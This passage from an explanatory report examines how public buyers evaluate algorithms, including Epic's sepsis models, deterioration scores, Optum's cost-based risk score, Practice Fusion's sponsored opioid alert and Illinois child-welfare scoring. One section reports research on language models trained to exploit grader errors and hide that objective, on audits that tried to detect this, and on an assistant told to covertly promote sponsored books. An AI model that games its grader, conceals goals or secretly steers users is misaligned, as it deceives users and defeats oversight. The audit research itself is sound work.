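|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge from hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% | – |
| Patient meets the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% | 0.60 |
| First sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% | 0.51 |

The discharge deadline includes scores recorded after the patient already has sepsis, when the record is full of evidence of it and a high score is no use as a warning. The middle row shows the usual test of such a model, and its result almost exactly matches the one from 2021. For the last row, the researchers discarded everything after the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. A PPV of 5% with a base rate of 4.9% means staff would have found about as many cases by checking the same number of patients at random.

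The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 reflects label leakage. Suppose a patient arrives at noon with a fever, and at 2 p.m. a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, which are one of version 1's inputs. At the 2.20 p.m. update, the patient's score jumps from 4 to 8, triggering an alert. At 3 p.m. the patient's organs have deteriorated enough to meet the formal criteria for sepsis. The usual test counts this as a correct prediction made 40 minutes early, even though the doctor learned nothing from it. If the deadline is 2 p.m., the highest score is 4 and the case counts as a miss.

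The patient is invented, but the sequence is typical. In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of the four kinds of order came before the patient met the criteria. Antibiotic orders came a median of 55 minutes before that point. Epic's training data would have strengthened the effect, because a model trained to predict when clinicians intervene is likely to give weight to the traces that interventions leave.

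Removing antibiotics from the inputs might not have been enough. The AUROC fell furthest, to 0.53, when Kamran and colleagues discarded the scores after the first blood culture order. It fell only to 0.61 when they discarded those after the first order for fluids. Doctors tend to order a blood culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, while fluids have many other uses. The model seems to have depended more on what followed an order when that order revealed more about the doctor's thinking.

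Epic's AUROC may also have fallen because earlier predictions have less data to draw on. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 clinical orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time they met the criteria. The plain model helps separate the two explanations because it used no orders, so it couldn't pick up doctors' suspicions from them. Its AUROC still fell by 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's. This roughly suggests that more than half of Epic's drop came from the harder task of predicting earlier, and the rest from losing the clues in clinicians' orders.

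The 0.47 figure also needs some care, because the test compares patients' highest scores over very different lengths of time. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, while those with sepsis met the criteria after a median of five. The highest of several hundred scores tends to exceed the highest of fifteen, which probably made both models look somewhat worse on the two stricter tests. The discharge test has the opposite bias, since patients with sepsis stayed three times as long as the others. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes the strictest result as no better than a coin toss, which is a safer conclusion than worse than a coin toss and still a bad result for a warning system.

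Both biases affect the plain model as much as Epic's, so the comparison between them is sound. Epic's model, which had access to the entire medical record, was 0.02 ahead of a model based mainly on vital signs in the usual test and 0.04 behind it in the strict one.

### Version 2

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of earlier ones. Epic also replaced billing codes with *Sepsis-3*, a clinical definition that requires a suspected infection (shown by a culture and antibiotics) and a measured decline in organ function. Hospitals can refit the model to their own past patients before switching it on. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version.

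*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's updated sepsis model at four US health systems, using 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays from just after each health system adopted it. All four had tuned the model locally. The researchers set the threshold separately at each site so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

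| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate among those tested | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV, per visit or stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| PPV, per score, for sepsis within 4 hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

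This time the vendor's figures held up. Version 1 was still running silently, so Wong and colleagues could compare the two versions on the same patients. Version 2 performed better at every site and every threshold. Version 1 had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs of 7% to 14%. Since even version 1 reached 0.84 here, comparing version 2's scores with the 0.63 from 2021 would be misleading, because much of that difference comes from the patients and the definition of sepsis.

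Version 2 also did well on the test that version 1 had failed, which counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Wong and colleagues found that its AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 under this restriction, to between 0.80 and 0.90, so leakage from doctors' orders explains little of its performance. The typical alert for a true case came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed any sign of recognising sepsis, depending on the site.

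The last row of the table shows a serious limitation. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient does not yet have a complete blood count result, because the model is unreliable without one. The researchers therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that time, which removed three in ten sepsis cases at Michigan. A hospital still has to treat these patients, and if they count as misses, Michigan's sensitivity falls from 60% to about 42%.

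The definition of sepsis also favours the model. Sepsis-3 requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated does not count as a case, and an alert for that patient would count as a false alarm. Staff at these four sites could see version 2's alerts, which might prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders could help turn a doubtful case into a recorded one. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because sepsis rates did not rise after the switch and the new alerts only replaced old ones.

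A silent run avoids that problem. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, silently ran a locally trained version 2 at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, in Massachusetts. Across 198,494 visits and stays, its AUROC was 0.89, compared with the 0.84 to 0.88 Epic reported. Its PPV at 60% sensitivity was 20%, at the top of Epic's range of 14% to 20%. Its PPV did not exceed 50% even at the highest thresholds.

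The silent run also helps explain why these AUROCs are so high. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission to the same hospital. Few of those patients had sepsis, and most were easy to rank below the gravely ill. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was only 0.75. A similar effect may explain part of the difference between Michigan and MetroHealth, where the median encounter lasted about five hours. The 0.75 is more useful to a ward manager than the 0.89, because the easy cases go home before reaching the ward.

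Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three official or research definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition, and the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. A buyer would probably choose between two competing products on a difference that large. They also repeated the test of scores from before treatment and reported no significant decline. But for Sepsis-3, the AUROC fell to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order. A measure of precision also rose, which suggests that the remaining group had a much higher rate of sepsis, so leakage may not explain the fall.

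These improvements do not reach every hospital that uses an Epic sepsis model. By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still on version 1.

### Patient-level and prediction-level scoring

Most of the figures so far are *patient-level*. The evaluator takes one score per stay, usually the highest before sepsis began, and checks whether it was high enough. In *prediction-level* scoring, the evaluator judges every score, or a regular sample, by whether sepsis followed within a set number of hours.

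A patient who stays four days gets nearly 400 scores. Suppose the patient's score passes the threshold on the first day, on the second, and three hours before sepsis begins on the fourth. Counted per stay, this is one success, but a nurse who had to respond to each alert would get two false alarms and one correct warning. This is why the PPVs per score in the table above are so much lower than those per stay. To find one case of sepsis that would begin within four hours, staff at the four health systems would have had to check between 24 and 69 high scores.

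Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated version 2 of Epic's sepsis model at both the patient level and the prediction level, using 31,951 visits and stays at three Boston-area hospitals. The model was running silently, without local tuning, and they used the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation. At the patient level, the AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV was 14.5%, or six false alarms for each correct alert. At the prediction level, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was 4%, or 24 false alarms for each correct alert.

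Tuttle and colleagues argue that patient-level scoring is biased as well as different. For patients with sepsis, their patient-level test used the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began, a period nobody could have identified at the time. This excluded any earlier false alarms. For patients without sepsis, the test used the highest score from the entire visit, but those visits lasted a median of 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alarm. In Kamran and colleagues' data, patients without sepsis were scored over a longer period than those with it, so this kind of test can overstate or understate a model's performance, depending on which patients are in the sample.

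The AUROC of 0.62 is well below other prediction-level results for version 2. Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours. Local tuning may account for some of the gap. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results. Their figure therefore doesn't reflect the model's ability to rank new arrivals above people who had been in hospital for days, although 72% of the sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours. Whether that ability should count is debatable, because staff already know who has just arrived.

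Both groups also discuss *silencing*, which means suppressing further alerts for several hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend it to reduce the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, close to guessing. They suggest that early false alarms blocked later alerts when sepsis was approaching. That figure may exaggerate the harm, because a nurse who responded to the first alert may still be watching the patient when the silence begins. Hospitals should still test the alerts as staff will receive them, including any silencing rule.

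The right unit of measurement depends on what an alert triggers. Patient-level results are a reasonable guide if an alert puts the patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, but the hospital needs the prediction-level PPV if every alert interrupts someone's work.

### Accuracy and the speed of care

Epic did not dispute Kamran and colleagues' numbers in its reply. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use, with different working arrangements. According to the spokesperson, those organisations reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis, and patients received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner with no increase in antibiotic use.

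This is fair in principle, because patients need better care rather than a higher AUROC, and an alert could speed up treatment by prompting a doctor to act on a suspicion. But the evidence for the lower death rate is weak. Dutta and colleagues trace it to a before-and-after study that used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis. A hospital that launches a sepsis campaign is likely to record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate per recorded case even if no additional patient survives. The findings on antibiotics conflict, since Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which the model did not improve their timing.

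*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) gives a clearer example of how a model can be less accurate than reported and still be useful. It studied a vendor's model for children in two emergency departments, where an alert to the nurse prompted staff to meet briefly about the patient. Only 0.34% of the 331,061 visits after the launch involved sepsis. The model was less accurate than the vendor had reported once the researchers accounted for the threshold and timing of the alerts in practice. Yet children with sepsis received their first fluids 16.7 minutes sooner than before the launch. The average time to antibiotics fell from 112 minutes to 102, a change of borderline statistical significance.

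Deaths within 30 days fell from 6% to 4% of sepsis cases, but this could have been chance. The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals between 2021 and 2024 may explain some of the faster care. Any real gain would be the combined effect of the alert and the staff discussion. A simple checklist could prompt the same discussions, and the study did not compare the model with one.

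### Six deterioration scores at Yale

Hospitals also use software to spot patients who are getting worse for any reason. The obvious simple baseline is the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which gives points for abnormal vital signs, such as fast breathing or low blood pressure. A nurse can add up the points on paper. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared NEWS with two other public checklists and three commercial products: the Epic Deterioration Index, the Rothman Index and eCART.

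The study used 362,926 stays on the general wards of seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system between 2019 and 2023. It counted a patient as having deteriorated if they died on the ward or moved from it to intensive care, which happened in 16,693 stays (4.6%). The AUROC measures how well each score predicted deterioration within the next 24 hours. The last two columns count the stays with at least one alert and the deteriorations caught, using thresholds chosen to give each score about the same sensitivity as a NEWS score of 5.

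| Score | Type | AUROC | Stays with an alert | Deteriorations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | Commercial | 0.895 | 73,761 | 13,989 |
| NEWS2 | Public checklist | 0.831 | 107,208 | 13,719 |
| NEWS | Public checklist | 0.829 | 115,301 | 14,055 |
| Rothman Index | Commercial | 0.828 | 76,287 | 11,805 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Commercial | 0.808 | 121,471 | 13,685 |
| MEWS | Public checklist | 0.757 | 131,572 | 13,792 |

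At these thresholds, Epic's index raised alerts in 6,170 more stays than NEWS and caught 370 fewer deteriorations. The difference is modest, but Epic's index did worse than a paper checklist despite drawing on an electronic record. NEWS had the higher AUROC at all seven hospitals. At a stricter threshold, the median warning time was eight hours for NEWS and one hour for Epic's index, counting missed cases as zero.

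eCART did far better than both. It caught almost exactly as many deteriorations as NEWS while raising alerts in 41,540 fewer stays, a reduction of more than a third. It also came first at every hospital.

Edelson and colleagues had a stake in that result. Their affiliations include AgileMD, the company that sells eCART, and Churpek helped develop the model. Designers' own studies tend to produce better results, as the research on violence risk tools found, so eCART's lead needs independent confirmation. The low ranking of Epic's index needs the same caution, because Epic competes with AgileMD. Edelson and colleagues cite three university studies of the index, and in two of them it appeared to outperform NEWS. One of those two counted calls to a rapid response team as deteriorations, and staff may have made some of the calls because they had seen a high Epic score.

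Staff at Yale could see the Epic and Rothman scores during care, whereas the researchers calculated eCART and NEWS afterwards. If a high Epic score led staff to treat a patient early and prevent a deterioration, that score would have counted as a false alarm. This is less likely to explain Epic's results, because the ranking was similar at hospitals that sent the alerts to nurses' phones and at those that did not. In a small study at Stanford, patients whose Epic score crossed a threshold of 65 appeared less likely to need emergency care than those just below it, so the index may help when staff act on it. At Yale, however, that threshold would have picked up only 30% of deteriorations.

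If the Yale results are broadly right, neither secrecy nor commercial ownership alone can explain why a product falls short. Of the three commercial scores, one performed well above NEWS, one performed about the same and one performed worse. The two versions of the sepsis model support the same conclusion, since Epic owns both and the second is clearly better.

How the products were built is a more promising explanation. eCART uses dozens of inputs, including changes over time. Its most important input is the need for extra oxygen, which the Rothman Index and MEWS leave out. Two others among its most important are the patient's fastest breathing rate and lowest blood pressure in the past 24 hours, and none of the other five scores uses either. Epic's second sepsis model introduced a new definition of sepsis, a different statistical method and local tuning, but no published test separates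 their effects.

Secrecy makes a weak product harder to recognise. Epic had not published the study behind its deterioration index, and it offers hospitals incentives to use its algorithms. US regulators had cleared eCART and the Rothman Index but not Epic's index. Edelson and colleagues propose NEWS as the standard comparison for any new warning score, because it is public, performs well and has established thresholds. A vendor's score would have to match NEWS on sensitivity or specificity, and the hospital could then see which raised fewer false alarms.

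## Systems with another objective: cost prediction and a sponsored prescribing alert

Sepsis and deterioration alerts at least target outcomes that hospitals want to prevent. Other health software has targeted next year's medical bills, or a drug company's sales, while its users believed it was helping them find and treat patients in need. People use the phrase "hidden objective" for three different situations:

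- A *misread proxy* is a proxy target that the supplier discloses but the buyer mistakes for the outcome it cares about.
- An *undisclosed proxy* is a proxy target, or a scoring rule, that the supplier never explains. The supplier may not intend to deceive anyone.
- A *concealed aim* is a purpose that the supplier deliberately keeps from the buyer or the users.

A buyer can find a misread proxy by asking exactly what the model predicts. An undisclosed proxy takes more work to find, and a supplier with a concealed aim may give false answers.

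Arkansas used an algorithm called RUGS to set people's hours of home care under Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) report in *The Fall of an Algorithm* that nobody in the state could explain to one recipient why the algorithm had cut that person's hours. The state abandoned RUGS three years later, after a state court invalidated it. The case resembles the problem of an undisclosed proxy because officials did not understand the criteria, but it does not show that a supplier had withheld them.

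### A risk score that predicted spending

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial product at a large academic hospital. It compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients, using records from 2013 to 2015.

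The product takes a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medication and costs but not race, and predicts how much the patient's care will cost the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for its programme. For those above the 55th, it asked their own doctors to consider enrolling them.

The score predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. A hospital that checked the score's calibration for cost by race would have found almost nothing wrong.

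Black patients were, however, sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. This count includes only diagnosed illnesses, so it could miss illness in patients who get less care. But blood pressure readings and laboratory tests, which depend less on diagnosis, also showed that Black patients were sicker.

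The score could predict cost accurately and still misjudge illness because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less. Even insured patients can find it hard to get to a clinic, take time off work or arrange childcare. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to discrimination and distrust of doctors. In a hypothetical example, two patients have the same four illnesses. One sees specialists regularly and will cost $12,000 next year, while the other misses appointments and will cost $10,200. A perfect cost model would rank the first patient higher, although both need the same help.

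### Replacing cost with health

To estimate how many places had gone to different patients because of the choice of target, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised Black patients' share of the patients the hospital automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

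That simulation relied on how ill patients actually were that year, which can't be known in advance. A second experiment gives a better idea of what a hospital could achieve. The researchers used the same kind of data to train three models of their own that differed only in their target. The middle columns show the share of all patients' costs or illness accounted for by the 3% of patients each model scored highest. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

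| Target of the model | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic illnesses | Black patients' share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target. The illness model's top group had about 40% more of the chronic illness than the cost model's, and nearly twice the share of Black patients. That group also accounted for about a quarter less of the spending, so a hospital that judged the models by how well they found expensive patients would have rejected the illness model. The Society of Actuaries used that kind of test when it compared the ten most widely used products of this type, including the one in the study. A hospital that followed this comparison carefully could have bought the best product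 for predicting spending when it needed one to identify illness.

Predicting cost made some sense, since these programmes are partly meant to save money. But according to Obermeyer and colleagues, they work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they raise spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable costs would therefore have been a better thing to predict, even for a hospital that cared only about its budget.

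Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, calls such a mismatch between target and purpose "target specification bias". A child-protection agency has the same problem when a model predicts removal from the family instead of abuse. Tal adds that decision-makers usually want to know what would happen under different choices. A care-management programme, for example, needs to find the patients it would help most, and these may not be the sickest. The illness model rests on the assumption that they are, which the study did not test.

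### What Optum said

The product was Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, telling it to stop using the product or show that it did not discriminate. The company replied that the researchers had confirmed its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do."

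In another statement, quoted in Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, Optum called both the hospital's use of the model and the researchers' conclusions "misleading". It said the cost prediction was one of many pieces of information for selecting patients, and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient was the most important.

Optum was right that the model predicted cost well, but this didn't help a hospital that needed to find sick patients. Obermeyer and colleagues had tested the argument about doctors, and their results show that doctors' judgment corrected very little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random among those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%. If it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level, the figure would have been 26.9%.

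The manufacturer responded more constructively in private. After hearing from the researchers, it repeated their analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They kept the same inputs and training process, so the fault lay in the choice of target rather than in the statistical method.

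Impact Pro is best described as a proxy that its users misread. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) gives a worked example based on this kind of product. The head of a hospital team calls the software a "risk engine" and is confused when someone asks which variable it predicts. The answer, total medical spending over one year, is in the developer's promotional material. Routine accuracy checks cannot reveal a mismatch between the model's target and the ideal one, because they compare the model only with its own target. Somebody has to write down the ideal target and test the scores against it.

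### A pain alert with a sponsor

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors a free online health record system. It earned money from advertising and from drug companies that paid for alerts in the software. About 30,000 practices used the system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020).

In January 2020, Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*. The company admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid maker to build an alert that would increase prescriptions. The department's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true, gives the details but calls the payer "Pharma Co. X". A department charging document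 against Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, identifies Purdue as the payer.

The scheme concerned extended-release opioids, which are highly addictive. The drug company's leading product was labelled only for severe, continuous pain that other treatments could not adequately control. By 2015 doctors were growing wary, and the average dose of that product was falling. Practice Fusion offered an alert aimed at patients who had never taken opioids and at those taking immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous and earned the drug company less.

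Practice Fusion's staff estimated that the alert would bring the drug company 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue. They understood that selling alerts on the basis of such returns was illegal. One employee told colleagues to leave the figures out of the written proposal and take the client through them instead. The two companies had earlier discussed a tool to screen patients for risk of opioid abuse but did not pursue it.

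The drug company paid $959,700 under the contract, which took effect in March 2016. Both sides declared in the contract that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage the use of the drug company's products. A doctor or regulator who asked to see the contract would have read this false assurance.

The drug company's marketing staff helped design the alert. Practice Fusion added extended-release opioids to the treatment options at their request. Its chief medical officer, who had no experience treating pain or prescribing these drugs, approved the change.

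The alert went live in July 2016. It first prompted the doctor to record a pain score from 0 to 10. If a patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, it suggested a longer pain questionnaire. It then prompted the doctor for a treatment plan and displayed a menu of nine entries in alphabetical order. "Opioid therapy", with short-acting and extended-release forms in brackets, appeared between physical therapy and "pain resolved".

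Four months before the launch, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had advised doctors to prefer treatments other than opioids for chronic pain and, if they did prescribe opioids, to start with the immediate-release kind. Staff at both companies read this guidance while designing the alert but left out its recommendations.

The alert appeared about 230 million times before it ended in the spring of 2019. Allscripts, a health software company that bought Practice Fusion in 2018, said the conduct predated the purchase, but the alert was still running afterwards.

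It is unclear how many prescriptions the alert caused. Practice Fusion admitted that doctors who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who did not. Some of that difference would exist anyway, because an alert about pain appears most often to doctors who treat many patients in pain. The company told its client in December 2016 that prescriptions had shifted towards extended-release opioids since the launch, but this comparison had no control group. At the same meeting it reported that only 39% of patients on these drugs had less pain, the lowest share for any treatment it had analysed. Those patients may have started with the worst pain, so the figure doesn't prove that the drugs worked less well. Still, both companies kept the alert running without evidence that it was helping patients.

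The government also alleged that Practice Fusion had made similar arrangements for thirteen other alerts. The company settled those claims without admitting them, and no court has ruled on them. The settlement requires an independent organisation to approve any future sponsored alert before Practice Fusion can switch it on.

### Why an accuracy test would have missed the scheme

The pain alert applied fixed rules to recorded pain scores. It made no predictions that an accuracy test could compare with outcomes. A test of whether it appeared for patients with repeated pain would have found almost no errors. The drug company influenced which treatments the alert listed and which patients triggered it.

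Only the alert's commercial purpose was secret. The Los Angeles Times reports that in 2017 researchers from both companies publicly described a study, covering about 13 million patients, of a tool with identical features.

Two other checks could have exposed the harm. A pharmacist could have compared the menu with the CDC's guidance, which was public before the launch. A clinic network could also have switched the alert on for a randomly chosen half of its doctors and compared their prescriptions with those of the other doctors. Practice Fusion and its client were tracking prescriptions because they regarded an increase as success.

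Neither check would have proved that anyone intended the harm, since a careless designer might have produced the same menu. Government investigators found proof of intent in internal emails and presentations. The harm to patients is the same whatever the motive, so a buyer that measures what doctors do after an alert can protect patients without knowing who paid for the alert.

### Searching for objectives planted in language models

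A language model could be trained to pursue a hidden objective that doesn't appear in any menu or written rule. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested whether auditors could find such an objective. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), one team trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that graded its answers, and to hide this objective. Other teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Several identified it, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, note that the team that could only send the model questions and read its answers failed.

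Follow-up work in 2026 has had mixed results. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour in 56 models and had an AI investigator look for them. Using only ordinary chat, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts, even with ten guesses per attempt. The best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined the model's internal activity did less well, and none of the tools supplied the training data that had mattered in 2025. Auditors can also raise false alarms. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an auditor examined an unmodified model under instructions that stopped the model from denying that it had a goal. The auditor correctly concluded in only 8% of trials that nothing was hidden. Under two other sets of instructions,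 it did so about half the time.

A supplier could also steer users without any special training. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a fifth of the books in a catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose a book using either a search engine or a chat assistant. People chose a sponsored book 61.2% of the time when the assistant promoted those books, compared with 22.4% with the search engine. When the researchers instructed the assistant to hide its intent, fewer than 10% of participants detected the promotion. Choosing a free book matters much less than choosing a drug, and doctors know more about their subject than most shoppers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to medicine.

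Predictive models, which make up most of the systems that courts and hospitals buy, are easier to examine from outside. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw, such as a lowered predicted risk for one group of patients, in each of 24 models that predict outcomes after a stroke. The language model GPT-6 Astra, which could see only the predictions, found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. It also reported many other problems, but 60% of those that a program could check failed the test Liu and Yang had set in advance, mostly because the effects were too small. This kind of audit shows how a score changes with its inputs. It might have revealed that Impact Pro's scores depended on past spending, but only health records could show that patients with equally high scores were not equally ill.

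As of December 2026, no predictive or generative system bought by a public body has been publicly documented to have a deliberately concealed objective. Practice Fusion's alert comes closest, but it followed fixed rules, and its users were largely independent doctors who got the software free. The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none exists, because public buyers may lack the access needed to find one. The auditors who succeeded in finding a concealed objective in 2025 had samples of the training data, while some US cities have had to sign a contract before they could try the product.

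## Child welfare: Illinois, England, Chile and a randomized trial

Child-protection agencies in the United States receive about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect a year. They can't visit every family, so staff decide within minutes whether to send an investigator, and they often don't send one when they should. Grimon and Mills (2026) calculate in *Better Together* that most children in California with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had an earlier report that nobody investigated.

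Anyone building a model for this decision has to choose between predicting death and severe injury and predicting removal from the family. Agencies most want to prevent death and severe injury, but these are so rare that a model has few cases to learn from. Removal is more common, but it is a proxy that depends on what courts and caseworkers decide. The product Illinois bought was designed to predict death and severe injury, while the Chilean and Colorado models were designed to predict removal.

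### Illinois: scores that looked like probabilities

Rapid Safety Feedback came from Eckerd Connects, a Florida non-profit that runs child-welfare services, and its for-profit partner, Mindshare Technology. The software compared each child named in an abuse allegation with past cases of death or severe maltreatment and scored the child from 1 to 100. Eckerd intended experienced reviewers to check the high-scoring cases and coach the investigators handling them.

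The company's main evidence was its record in Hillsborough County, Florida. Lindert (2016), testifying to Congress for Eckerd, said that no child in its care there had died of maltreatment in the three years after the programme began. A commission's report described this as a "100 percent reduction in child fatalities", according to the Chronicle of Social Change's *Los Angeles Eyes Florida's Child Fatality Prevention System*. Such deaths are rare in any one county and their number fluctuates from year to year, so without a comparison group, three years with none cannot show that the software saved anyone. Eckerd was still arranging an independent evaluation when it began work on launches in Illinois and four other states.

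Illinois's programme cost $366,000, according to the Associated Press (2017). The state had not invited competing bids. Two inspectors general found that the child-welfare department had wrongly classified the deal as a grant, which let it avoid the state's bidding rules. A Chicago Tribune passage that a reader posted beneath *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program* (Miller, 2017) describes their joint report.

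Miller also quotes the Tribune's main findings. The system gave more than 4,100 children a 90% or greater probability of death or serious injury, and gave 369 of them, all under nine, a 100% probability. The alerts overwhelmed caseworkers. A 17-month-old girl who died in April 2017, after at least ten abuse investigations, had not received a high score. In December 2017 the department's director, Beverly Walker, ended the programme because it "didn't seem to be predicting much".

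Eckerd Connects replied that 4,100 was less than 3% of the more than 150,000 cases it had analysed over two years. It said that a score showed how closely a child matched past cases and did not forecast death or injury. It called the wording on the state's portal confusing and said it had corrected the wording. It also blamed errors in the state's data. The Tribune had found data-entry errors in two of the cases that the system missed, and the software also failed to link investigations of siblings or of other adults in the same home.

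The 3% figure is a fair response to the complaint about volume, since 4,100 cases over two years is about 40 a week across a large state. But it doesn't address the complaint about calibration. If the scores had been probabilities, at least 3,700 of those children would have been killed or severely injured within two years, which, by Eckerd's own account, nobody should have expected.

A score can be badly calibrated and still rank children usefully. Suppose one child in 1,000 comes to severe harm overall, but one in 50 among those scoring 90 or more. The high scorers are at 20 times the average risk and deserve a second look. But a caseworker who reads "90%" will overestimate the danger 45-fold, and will stop trusting the system after the first few dozen false alarms. Eckerd could have avoided this by grouping past cases by score and showing the share of each group that ended in death or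 severe injury.

It is harder to judge whether the tool ranked children's risk well. A few prominent deaths with low scores are weak evidence against it, because a tool that flagged 3% of children, including half of those who later died, would be remarkable and would still miss the other half. Walker said the tool was not predicting any of the bad cases. That would be strong evidence against it if based on a full count, but the published examples are individual cases.

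*Examining the effects of the Eckerd rapid safety feedback process* (2022) followed a statewide launch of the programme over several years. It compared high-risk children whose cases received the extra review and coaching with others who received standard care, and found no reduction in severe maltreatment within 12 months of the earlier investigation. The odds ratio was 1.05, where 1 means no difference and a figure below 1 would have favoured the programme. The study tested the package as a whole, so the coaching could be at fault, or a better investigation might not still protect a child a year later. Agencies in at least seven other states were using variants of the programme when Illinois dropped it, five years before this result appeared.

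### England: models that nobody was selling

In 2020, What Works for Children's Social Care, an English research body, built models with four local authorities. Practitioners in each authority chose two outcomes to predict, eight in all. Most concerned escalation, such as whether a child would go from a first contact to a formal protection plan within a year. The researchers had three to seven years of records and tried the models with and without the text of social workers' reports.

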